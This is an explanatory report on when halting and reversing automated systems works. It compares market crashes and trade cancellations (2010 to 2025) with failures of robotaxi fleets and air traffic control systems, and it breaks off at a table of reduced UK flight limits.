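A long wait before settlement makes cancelling easier but exposes the clearing house, NSCC, to more risk. If a firm sells shares at $30 and fails before it delivers them, NSCC has to buy them elsewhere, and by then they may cost $33. NSCC covers this risk by collecting deposits, known as margin, from its members. Prices can move further in three days than in one, so a longer wait calls for larger deposits.

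US regulators have therefore kept shortening the wait. Shares once took five business days to settle. The SEC adopted a three-day limit in 1993, and the wait fell to two days in 2017, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules Implementing T+1*. It fell again to one day on 28 May 2024. Gary Gensler, by then SEC chairman, argued that halving the wait would reduce the margin firms had to put up, according to Cooley's *T+2 goes to T+1* (2023). Two commissioners dissented, largely because they thought the industry needed more time to prepare.

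One day has been enough time to cancel trades so far, since a review normally takes an hour at most. The Berkshire Hathaway error came six days after the change to one-day settlement. The NYSE took until nearly 4 p.m. to cancel those trades, which was slow but still the day before they were due to settle. Exchanges could run out of time in a harder case. Some of the delay on 6 May came from exchanges arguing over the percentage, and with one-day settlement they would have had only that night to finish.

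### Tokenised shares

Instant settlement would leave no time to cancel a trade before it settles. Most proposals for it involve tokenised shares. These are shares, or claims on shares held elsewhere, recorded and transferred as digital tokens on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. On many blockchains, a transfer becomes final within minutes, and nobody can reverse it.

DTC has built that power into its own version. Under the plan in the SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company's Development* (2025), a broker or bank can ask DTC to turn some of its shares into tokens. DTC locks the shares in a separate account and issues matching tokens to the firm's digital wallet. The firm can then send the tokens directly to another firm at any hour, without asking DTC. The service went live on 28 October 2026.

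Tokens can move only between wallets that DTC has registered and checked, and DTC keeps a "root wallet" that can override the others. Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff No-Action Relief for DTC Pilot* (2025) explains that DTC can use it to force a transfer or to turn a token back into an ordinary entry. DTC must report any such use to SEC staff every quarter. The no-action letter reserves this power for erroneous entries, lost tokens and malfeasance. A sale at an absurd price isn't obviously any of these, so an exchange would probably have to void the trade before DTC could step in. If the receiving firm has already passed the token on, DTC has to choose whose token to take.

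Other versions differ in how much of the old window they keep:

- Nasdaq won approval in March 2026 to trade tokenised shares, but its trades still settle after one day, on the same systems as ordinary shares (FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Framework for Tokenized Securities Trading*).
- The NYSE announced a plan in January 2026 for a separate platform with round-the-clock trading and instant settlement (Mondaq's *Digital Asset Developments*).
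- In September 2026 the SEC gave a five-year exemption to a new type of venue with nearly instant settlement, which does not have to register as an exchange (National Law Review's *The SEC's Innovation Exemption*).

Trades would be hardest to cancel on the new venues. The exchanges' common rule on clearly erroneous trades does not appear to cover these venues, because they are not exchanges. Traders there also deal with a pool of share tokens and payment tokens instead of with each other. A program sets the price from the ratio between the two kinds of token, so every sale changes the price for the next person. If someone voided a bad sale ten minutes later, everyone who had traded since would have traded at a price that sale had helped to set.

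### What else makes cancellation possible

The window before settlement makes trades easier to cancel, but exchanges can also cancel them after it closes. In June 2010, US Bancorp preferred shares sold for a tenth of their value. Those trades would normally have settled by 23 June, but the NYSE did not decide to cancel them until 27 July. It could do so more than a month later because the share market has other features that make cancellation possible.

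One reason is that every trade can be traced to a known firm. An exchange may not know who sold a share for a cent, but it knows which member sent the order, and the member knows its customer. DTC copied this arrangement for tokens by letting only its own participants register wallets and making each participant responsible for whatever happens in its wallets.

Those firms have also agreed to the exchange's rulings before any dispute arises. Someone who bought a share for one cent has good reason to refuse to give it back, so if the exchanges had needed consent from whoever stood to lose from cancelling each of the 20,761 trades, they would rarely have got it.

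Trades can also be cancelled because shares of the same company are interchangeable. DTC keeps shares in bulk, and a broker's account records how many it is owed, not which ones. Someone who sold 100 shares by mistake is therefore fully restored by any 100 shares of the same company. This is essential once the first buyer has resold the shares. The commercial law that governs shares held at DTC protects a firm that acquires them without knowing of anyone else's claim, so a cancellation generally cannot recover them from later buyers. The first buyer then has to find equivalent shares, which it can do in any open market.

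Money covers whatever the shares do not. Even a buyer who cannot return the shares can pay what they are worth.

### What a cancellation leaves behind

These supports undo the first seller's loss, but they do not always protect traders later in the chain. Suppose a share normally worth about $30 crashes, and A's stop-loss order sells 100 shares to B at one cent each. B pays $1 and a minute later resells them to C at $28 each, for $2,800. The exchange then cancels the first trade because the price was absurd, but lets the second stand because $28 is less than 7% below $30.

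In NSCC's records, B had bought 100 shares and sold 100, so it owed nothing. With the purchase deleted, B owes C 100 shares that it doesn't have. It buys them at $30, for $3,000, and loses $200.

| | If both trades stand | If the exchange cancels only the first |
|---|---|---|
| A | loses $2,999 | no gain or loss |
| B | gains $2,799 | loses $200 |
| C | gains $200 | gains $200 |

The cancellation has moved nearly all of A's loss to B, who had made the matching gain. C keeps its bargain, and B now pays for it. If the exchange also cancelled the second trade, B would be back where it started. But if C had already sold the shares to D at $29, C would then have to buy 100 shares at $30 and would lose $100. The loss disappears only if the exchange cancels every trade in the chain, including many at good prices.

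Some chains of trades also extend beyond the share market. A trading firm might buy 1,000 shares of an index fund for $10 each when they are worth $40, and sell $40,000 of E-minis at the same moment to lock in the gain. If the stock exchanges then cancelled the fund purchase, the futures sale would still stand because it happened at the CME. A firm that sold its futures at 2:50 p.m. on 6 May, with the E-mini at 1,096, would have been down about $800 by 2:53, when the price had reached 1,118. This risk made some firms stop trading during the crash.

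### When the shares did not exist

In Tokyo in 2005, a clearing house had to deal with a trade that nobody could complete. On 8 December, the first day of trading in a small company called J-Com, the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen, but at 9:27 a.m. it offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. That was more than 41 times the number of J-Com shares in existence, according to The Japan Times' *Mizuho Securities mars J-Com's market debut* (2005).

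Nobody got a share for one yen. According to the exchange's account, *To All Investors and Concerned Parties*, the first trades went through at 672,000 yen, which set daily price limits 100,000 yen above and below that. The system then treated the rest of Mizuho's order as an offer at the lower limit, 572,000 yen, and buyers kept taking it. Mizuho tried several times to withdraw the order, but each attempt failed because a fault in the exchange's system stopped it from withdrawing a repriced order while buyers were still trading against it. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for entering the request wrongly, and later apologised.

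The trades were due to settle on Tuesday 13 December. Mizuho reportedly still needed nearly 100,000 shares for its buyers, but J-Com had only 14,500. When a seller delivers late, the usual remedies are to charge it for the delay or to buy the missing shares in the market, but neither could work here because there were not enough shares.

On Monday the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation changed the terms. Mizuho would pay 912,000 yen in cash for each share it could not deliver, bringing its total loss to around 40 billion yen, according to The Japan Times' *J-Com to cost 912,000 yen a share* (2005). The Tokyo Stock Exchange's president said in *President & CEO's Discourse* that this would avert a large-scale failure to settle. The exchange kept J-Com shares halted until settlement ended and reopened trading on 14 December.

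Buyers did better under cash settlement than they would have if the exchange had cancelled the trades, which would only have returned their money. Under the cash terms, someone who bought at 572,000 yen made 340,000 yen a share, and even a buyer at the day's upper limit of 772,000 yen made 140,000. Mizuho was large enough to pay for this, and it did. If a smaller broker had made the same mistake and gone bankrupt, the clearing house would have owed the buyers the money.

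The three-day wait for settlement helped here too. The clearing house announced its terms two business days after the error. With one-day settlement, the shares would have been due on the Friday, before the clearing house had decided on any terms.

### What stayed as it was

In Tokyo, the clearing house found a remedy for every buyer to whom Mizuho could not deliver shares. On 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled only trades past the 60% line. In its slides, the SEC staff counted the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., grouped by how far each price was below its 2:40 level. The last column estimates how much less the sellers received than their shares were worth at 2:40.

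| Price below 2:40 level | Trades left standing | Sellers' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 63,890 | $58–131 million |
| 20–30% | 12,923 | $21–37 million |
| 30–40% | 6,112 | $13–20 million |
| 40–50% | 2,519 | $6–10 million |
| 50–60% | 1,682 | $8–13 million |

The estimates are calculated from what buyers paid. In the last group, for example, they paid $8.3 million. Those shares had been worth $16.7 million if every price was down exactly 50%, and $20.8 million if every price was down 60%.

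These sellers' total shortfall was between $105 million and $210 million. The shares in all the cancelled trades had been worth $212.4 million, so the shortfall the exchanges left in place may have been nearly as large as the one they reversed. Most of it came from the mildest group, whose prices were bad but not extreme. Some of those sellers may have knowingly accepted the price, since the market was falling that day, but many had stop-loss orders that sold their shares automatically.

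Exchanges could not cancel the crash's other effects, because those were not trades. Clearing houses asked for substantially more margin on Friday morning because prices had swung so much, and firms had to pay it whether or not their own trades had been cancelled. The CFTC and SEC staffs also wrote that the swings had undermined confidence in the markets.

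## What happened in markets that lacked one of these conditions?

The trading pause and the cancellations of 6 May 2010 depended on a shared price, rules agreed beforehand, time before settlement and, for the E-mini, a single body that could stop trading. Flash events have also hit government bonds, currencies, European shares and cryptocurrencies, where at least one of these conditions was missing. The missing conditions varied by market, and people dealt with the damage in different ways.

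### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

The US government borrows by selling bonds, called Treasuries, that pay fixed amounts. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at its current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. Just after 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes. By 9:45 it had risen back to 1.99%. The note's price rose by roughly 1.4% and then lost most of that gain.

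That is tiny next to a share falling to one cent, but it was very unusual for Treasuries. The yield's range that day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had a wider range, and all three brought major policy news. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the staffs of five agencies including the U.S. Department of the Treasury, is the main account. The only notable news the staffs found was slightly weak retail sales figures at 8:30 a.m. Such figures would normally lower the yield by about 0.02 points. It fell 0.11 points in the next 25 minutes, and the sharp swing came more than half an hour after that, with no apparent trigger.

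Nobody halted trading. Treasury futures trade on a CME Group exchange that had circuit breakers, but the move did not trigger them. Dealers trade the bonds themselves mainly on two electronic platforms, BrokerTec and eSpeed, and neither had a circuit breaker.

The public could see futures trades in real time, but no rule required the same for bond trades. This mattered less than it might have, because the prices of the two moved together with a lag of about five milliseconds, so anyone watching the futures had a good idea of what the bonds were worth.

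None of the platforms that the staffs examined cancelled or adjusted a trade. There was little to cancel, because the price moved in small steps and never jumped to an absurd level. Someone who bought at a yield of 1.86% and sold at 1.99% lost about 1.2% and had no remedy.

The price probably stayed continuous because some market makers kept quoting. Banks widened their spreads and for a while offered almost no bonds for sale. Firms that trade by computer on their own account quoted smaller amounts but kept their spreads tight. Orders in the book fell to about 20% of their usual level for that time of day, a much milder drop than the E-mini's on 6 May 2010.

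Nine months later the staffs had still found no single cause, even with trading records that identified the firms.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Currencies have no central exchange. Banks, trading firms and their customers deal with one another directly or on about 60 or 70 electronic platforms, and no consolidated tape combines the prices. No rule requires the platforms to have trading halts. Two of the largest, EBS and Thomson Reuters Matching, had none, although the CME, where pound futures trade, did.

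Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few people trade sterling, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in under 40 seconds. The table takes its times from *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by central bankers for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The spot price is the price for exchanging the currencies now.

| Time | Spot price of £1 on Reuters | Futures at the CME |
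|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.2600 | Trading |
| 00:07:11 | $1.2494 | Trading |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | Ten-second pause begins |
| 00:07:34 | $1.20 | No trades allowed below $1.2217 |
| 00:07:41 | $1.1491 | No trades allowed below $1.2217 |

The floor of $1.2217 was a daily price limit, which the futures reached at 00:07:29. They stayed there for two minutes, and then the CME's rules halted them for another two. Trading restarted with a lower floor at 00:11:29, and 28 seconds later a second ten-second pause began. In the almost five minutes from the start of the first pause to the end of the last one, the futures were paused, halted or at the first floor for all but about 32 seconds.

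The pause in CME futures trading may have made the fall worse. Many dealers' programs use the CME price to help set their own quotes, and use the futures to offset what they buy. They could do neither during the pause, and a program that cannot check its price usually widens its spread or stops quoting. Spreads in the spot market widened sharply around when the first pause began.

However, the pause followed a large fall, which would also have made dealers cautious, and BIS could not separate the two effects. Forced selling is another possible cause that fits the price path well. Dealers who had sold options on the pound needed to sell more pounds as it fell, to keep their risk balanced. Together with customers' stop-loss and similar orders, this could have produced up to £3.5 billion of selling, compared with just over £2 billion that traded on the CME and Reuters in ten minutes. The potential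 selling rose steeply below $1.24 and levelled off near the pound's lowest price, so the fall may have ended because the forced sellers had finished.

The CME's halt also covered a much smaller part of the market than the E-mini pause did in 2010. The CME normally handled only 5 to 10% of sterling trading, though its share probably rises when markets are thin. The halt let most of the selling continue and removed a price that the other venues relied on.

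Nobody could say for certain how far the pound had fallen. The low on Reuters was $1.1491, and other platforms reported lower trades. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* gave the low as $1.06 or $1.12, depending on the data provider. The discrepancy affected contracts that refer to the low. For example, an option that expires worthless if the pound ever touches $1.13 would still be valid on the Reuters figure but worthless on either of the lower figures.

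After the 2010 crash, the exchanges agreed on one cut-off for cancelling trades. Currency dealers told the central bankers that they did not feel able to agree on a common low, because they feared breaking competition or conduct rules. Some firms did cancel or reprice trades, but often through private agreements or the terms of particular contracts, so a customer whose stop-loss order had sold pounds at $1.15 could get help from one dealer and none from another.

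No major financial institution suffered a material loss. By about 00:20 the pound had settled 2.2% below its pre-crash level, so new trading had reversed most of the fall.

### European shares, 2 May 2022

On a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He or she typed the amount into the field for the number of units, not the field for their value, and created an order worth $444 billion. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator, describes what happened next:

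- A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.
- Limits that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of the order.
- The trading system blocked another seven orders, leaving $189 billion. A program then began selling these shares in small pieces, on a schedule that was meant to last all day.
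- Other controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, while the program was running.
- The trader cancelled the rest at 9:10 a.m., 14 minutes after placing the order.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. While the bank's own order was still running, its staff were asking colleagues and checking the news to find out why prices had dropped.

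Each exchange could halt the shares it traded, but nobody could halt all 13 markets together. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022) reported that each share on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges had its own threshold for a halt. An order spread over 349 shares can push an index down a long way while moving many of the shares by less than their thresholds. A market-wide breaker like the American one would not have helped, because it takes effect only after a 7% fall.

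Everyone could see prices, so that condition held. The exchange could also have cancelled trades but chose not to. Nasdaq Stockholm told Fortune (2022) that a market participant had caused the drop, its own systems had worked properly, and it saw no reason to cancel. Knight Capital got much the same answer in 2012. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of what it had sold, which is roughly the loss from selling into a 4% dip and buying back afterwards. People who sold during those minutes for their own reasons, or through stop-loss orders, had no remedy.

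Citigroup lost more to the fines than to the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA complained, among other things, that the London desk had no firm limit on the total size of a basket, although the equivalent New York desk had had one since 2013.

A month after the crash, the head of the EU's markets regulator said the event showed a need to review temporary halts (Jones, Reuters, 2022). The regulator later issued guidance on how national authorities should supervise the setting of circuit breakers, according to a summary by Hungary's central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank.

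### Cryptocurrencies, 10 and 11 October 2025

The crypto market had no authority over all its venues, no agreed price and no common rule on errors. On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrencies fell heavily. Because the news was real, this was only partly a flash event. But automated rules then made the fall much worse, and on some exchanges prices fell far more than the news could explain.

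Most of the damage was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) puts trading in them on centralised exchanges at about $58.5 trillion in 2024, more than three times the trading in the coins themselves. Traders can take positions much larger than their deposits, so someone who puts down $1,000 can bet $10,000 on a coin rising and lose the whole deposit if the price falls 10%.

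The exchange closes a losing position before the trader's deposit runs out, so that it isn't left with the loss. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on this process, called liquidation, to stay solvent. Closing a bet on a rise means selling, which pushes the price down and triggers the next liquidation. Stop-loss orders feed a crash in the same way, except that in a liquidation the exchange imposes the sale.

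If the price falls too fast, the exchange cannot sell in time. Suppose the coin drops 12% before anyone takes over the $10,000 position. The loss is $1,200 and the deposit covers only $1,000, which leaves a $200 shortfall. Exchanges keep a reserve for such shortfalls. When the reserve is not enough, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes the positions of traders who had correctly bet on the fall. These traders lose any further profit, and those who made the bet to protect coins they owned are left with unprotected coins in the middle of a crash.

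*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions closed in this way that day on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on a blockchain. The closures covered 75 coins and were concentrated in about five minutes. Hyperliquid publishes its rules in advance, and anyone can check on its ledger that it followed them. This made the closures predictable in principle but not reversible.

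Across all exchanges, more than $19 billion of positions were liquidated in 24 hours, including $3.21 billion in one minute, according to CoinGecko, a crypto data company. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, and traders' losses were smaller. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* reported that nearly 1.7 million traders were affected.

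Whether a trader was liquidated depended on which exchange's price counted. Customers of Binance, the largest exchange, could use a token called USDe as their deposit. USDe is designed to stay at $1, but on Binance it fell as low as $0.66. At that price a deposit of 10,000 tokens counts as only $6,600, and the exchange may liquidate a position that was safe a few minutes earlier. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) described many coins that seemed to trade on Binance far below their prices elsewhere. The law firm Seward & Kissel noted that the price used for liquidations came from a single source, and thought that an index of several exchanges might have changed the outcome.

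Binance also said that customers' limit orders from years earlier had deepened the fall in some coins, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). These orders sat in the order book at very low prices and had much the same effect as the stub quotes of 2010.

Binance did not cancel the trades, but it compensated some of the customers who lost money. It paid about $283 million to customers who had used USDe or either of two other tokens as deposits and lost positions when those tokens fell. Two days later it promised another $300 million for customers with forced liquidations, and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions. Binance decided who qualified, and customers had no rule from which they could have known in advance what to expect.

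Binance denied in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that the three tokens had caused the crash. According to its records, the market reached its low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC, and the tokens fell severely after 21:36. If those times are right, the tokens cannot have caused the main fall, but they could still have caused later liquidations, which Binance paid for. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed Binance's marketing campaigns for the crash's severity, but both companies have an interest in their own version.

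### Reversing a theft on Ethereum

Binance is a company, so it could at least decide to pay. A public blockchain such as Ethereum has no company in charge. A transfer stands if it follows the rules in the network's software, and the people who run the network's computers can reverse it only by changing those rules.

They did so once, in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Investors had paid into it in ether, Ethereum's currency. In June someone exploited a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether. The program held the stolen ether for several weeks before the thief could withdraw it. This delay gave people time to act, as the days before a share trade settles do, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

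In July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, arguing that a ledger whose owners can rewrite it is no better than a bank. They kept running the old software, and on their version the theft was never reversed. The two ledgers became separate currencies, now called Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

This reversal was easier than most would be because the ether was in one place, the exact amount was known, and the thief had not yet sold it. If hundreds of people had bought it in good faith, taking it back would have robbed them, and it is hard to imagine the majority agreeing to that.

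### A circuit breaker inside the token

Nobody can halt every venue where a token trades, so *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi* (2026), by Vander Vos of the token issuer Circle, proposes putting the halt in the token itself. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means trading and lending through programs on a blockchain. The proposal relies on the fact that every transfer of a token has to go through the program that controls it.

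The program stores one extra number, the time when the pause on transfers ends. Before each transfer, it compares the current time with that number and rejects the transfer if the pause is still running. To start a pause, the program sets the number to five minutes from now.

Vander Vos suggests three ways to decide when to start:

- The program checks the price on every transfer. This catches every move that a transfer could reveal, but each user pays for the check and transfers become slower.
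- An outside service watches the price and triggers the pause. This is cheaper and allows more careful analysis, but anyone who hacks or misleads the service can freeze the token.
- The program checks at intervals, by time or by trading volume. This spreads the cost, but a crash between two checks goes unnoticed.

Many tokens exist on several blockchains, so a pause on one would also trigger a message to the others. The holders of each token would vote on the limits and pay for the system.

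In the first method, rejecting the transfer that triggers a pause would also erase the pause, because Ethereum undoes every change made by a rejected transaction. To fix this, the program would have to end the transfer without raising an error or moving any tokens. Vander Vos reports no test of the design.

A bigger weakness is that the pause stops only transfers of the token. When one Binance customer sells a coin to another, Binance usually just updates its own records, and the token does not move on the blockchain. Trading perpetual futures does not move the token at all. Most of the liquidations of October 2025 would therefore have continued during a pause. Dealers might also have lost a price they used, as currency dealers did when the CME halted sterling futures.

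A five-minute freeze is also not entirely safe, because someone who needs to sell the frozen token to save a loan elsewhere cannot, and may lose the collateral for that loan. The proposal also includes no auction for restarting trade, although the pauses of 2015 and 2020 suggest that how trading reopens matters a great deal. Still, for trading that actually takes place on a blockchain, the proposal comes closer than anything else discussed here to a halt that covers every venue.

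### The events side by side

| Event | Who could halt | Price all could see | Rule on errors | What people undid | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2010 | CME for the E-mini; the market-wide breaker did not apply | Yes | Yes, with a cut-off chosen afterwards | 20,761 trades | Sellers above the cut-off; some buyers who had resold |
| Treasuries, 2014 | CME Group for futures; no breaker for bonds | Futures yes, bonds only partly | Not tested | Nothing | Those who bought at the top |
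| Sterling, 2016 | CME for futures; nobody for the whole market | No | Private contracts | Some trades | Sellers at the low without an agreement |
| European shares, 2022 | Each exchange, for its own market | Yes | Yes, but Nasdaq Stockholm saw no case for using it | Nothing in Stockholm | Citigroup; others who sold in the dip |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Each company, for its own exchange | No | None in common | No trades; Binance paid some customers | Liquidated traders; winners whose positions exchanges closed; Binance |
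| The DAO, 2016 | Nobody | Not needed, as the loss was in ether | None | The theft, on one of two ledgers | Investors on the old ledger |

Treasury prices recovered within minutes without a halt, so a halt is not always necessary for recovery. Investors in The DAO got their ether back although nobody had authority over Ethereum, so a reversal does not always need a standing authority, though it may need most of the people involved to agree.

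Six cases are not enough to measure how much each condition helps. Nor do they show that partial halts do harm, even though sterling had several halts and a violent swing while Treasuries had no halts and a mild one. The Treasury event happened during a busy morning and the sterling event at midnight, and options hedging may account for much of the difference. Which event was worse also depends on the measure, since BIS found that trading conditions in Treasuries stayed poor for several days, while sterling had largely recovered by the next day.

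This list also includes only events that went badly enough to make the news or prompt an inquiry. Only one of Stop Logic's pauses in the E-mini became famous. If halts often stop a fall early, most of those successes will be missing from it.

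## Can automated vehicles and freight systems be halted and put right?

Anyone who wants to halt automated vehicles or freight systems has to know what the stop will do. An order book can be left paused, but a stopped car may be blocking an ambulance. An aircraft in flight has to land before its fuel runs out, and the load in a refrigerated lorry may start to spoil if the lorry breaks down.

The remedies for the flash crash of 6 May 2010 relied on the authority to halt trading, a halt that did little harm, a common measure, agreed rules and time before trades settled. Transport companies and regulators can often stop a fleet, but they find it much harder to do so without causing harm, or to reverse what the fleet has already done.

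### The safe stop

Engineers who design automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition", which is narrower than "safe stop". It means a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. If a car loses a sensor on a motorway, it should probably stop on the hard shoulder. If it can't get there, stopping in its lane may be the best option left, although another driver might hit it.

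Engineers define a "minimal risk condition" by the risk of a crash. A car that blocks a fire engine can therefore be in a minimal risk condition without having stopped safely, because blocking its way may itself cause serious harm.

Developers generally program self-driving cars to stop when the software cannot determine what to do, according to Fortune (2025). Two failures in San Francisco involved stops of this kind by robotaxis, which are driverless taxis that use machine learning to recognise what is around them.

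On 2 October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes what followed. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and came to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again.

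Pulling over is usually safer than standing in a traffic lane, but here it increased the risk of further injury, and the DMV thought it might have caused some. Staying at the first stop would have been safer, but the software could have determined that only by detecting the person under the car. The CME could pause trading in 2010 without knowing why prices had fallen, because the pause was equally harmless whatever the cause. No one could have stepped in to stop the car, because its movement probably lasted only a few seconds. At 7 mph a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and it also needed time to speed up and slow down.

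The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. It had the authority to do so immediately. A suspension has no set length, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise had to stop all commercial driverless service until it showed that it had corrected the problems, and requesting a hearing would not delay the order.

The DMV lacked information about the crash. The day after it happened, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the car's first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. They learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The consolidated tape shows everyone every bad price in a share crash, but the best record of this accident belonged to the company under investigation.

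### A blackout stops hundreds of cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, another robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the area.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its plan is safe. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

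Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) later reported that the company had about 70 remote workers, in the United States and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty for the Bay Area alone, each would have been responsible for more than eleven cars. That can work if the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds need it at once, much as falling prices made many market makers' programs stop together in 2010.

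The fullest account of the consequences is second-hand, in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation of city records by the magazine Fast Company. It gives these figures:

- Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, which adds up to more than 50 hours of standing cars.
- People had to move about 60 cars by hand.
- One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.
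- Another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation for several minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the calls.

A single car waiting at a dark junction is a nuisance. Six in the same junction, as happened at Fisherman's Wharf, close it.

The cars had stopped separately, and no person or rule halted the whole fleet until Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening. According to GSMinfo, the company did this after Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had struggled to reach it, wrote to one of its chief executives to demand a suspension. Waymo could stop every car from one place, as the CME could stop the E-mini, but the city could not.

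Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. Stopping them in place would have made the jam worse. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*.

### Stopped cars in 2026

Waymo then updated the software in all its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. Such an update can reach a whole fleet quickly. A recall can also correct many cars. In June 2026 a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Neither remedy can undo a trip that has already gone wrong.

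A different problem caused the next mass stoppage in San Francisco, in early July, when Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car uses power while it waits, unlike an order in a halted market. Once the battery is flat, advice from a remote worker can't help, and somebody has to come and move the car.

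Police officers and firefighters often do this work. Blasting News counted at least six cases in which they had to move a stuck Waymo car during an emergency. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo has its own roadside team and local towing partners, but refused to say how often it uses them. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre at Stanford Law School, has argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its failures.

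Hiring more remote workers would shorten the queues but would not remove every risk. Blasting News describes a case in which a remote worker told a robotaxi to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

### Keeping aircraft on the ground

Air traffic control avoids much of this trouble with the ground stop, in which officials hold aircraft at their departure airports while those already in the air fly on and land. The order applies only where stopping is safe. Two recent failures, both in ordinary software without machine learning, show how well ground stops work and what their drawbacks are.

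The US system that sends pilots safety notices, such as warnings of closed runways or broken equipment, failed at 20:28 UTC (3:28 p.m. Eastern time) on 10 January 2023, according to OPSGROUP's *US flights delayed after Notam system failure*. Contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with a backup. Billy Nolen, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave the Senate his account in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). Technicians worked through the night and a hotline gave users updates. At about 7:15 a.m., with the morning rush approaching, Nolen stopped all departures in the country.

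The ground stop was therefore ordered by a person, almost 16 hours after the fault, rather than triggered automatically like a market circuit breaker. The FAA (2023) let Newark and Atlanta restart at about 8:15 because of congestion there, and according to Nolen's statement the stop ended at 9:07. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights that day and delayed more than 9,500, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Federal Aviation Administration’s NOTAM System Failure and Its Impacts* (2024).

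Senator Ted Cruz pointed out at the hearing that Canada's notice system also failed that day and its planes kept flying. This is a fair reason to doubt that the American stop was necessary, but not a conclusive one, because the two faults were apparently unrelated and pilots in the two countries may have been missing different information.

One of the FAA's repairs was to add a delay before the main database updates its backup, so that staff have time to catch a bad change before it corrupts both copies. This resembles the delay between a trade and its settlement.

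### One flight plan and 700,000 passengers

The British failure began at 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces it to one valid flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, used software that looked for the point where each route left UK airspace. For this flight it picked Deauville in France, coded DVL. But the airline's original plan used DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived.

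The software treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down to keep the data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data. After that they would depend on staff who could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of air traffic in Europe, therefore limited the number of flights.

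| From | Flights allowed per hour in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | 360 |
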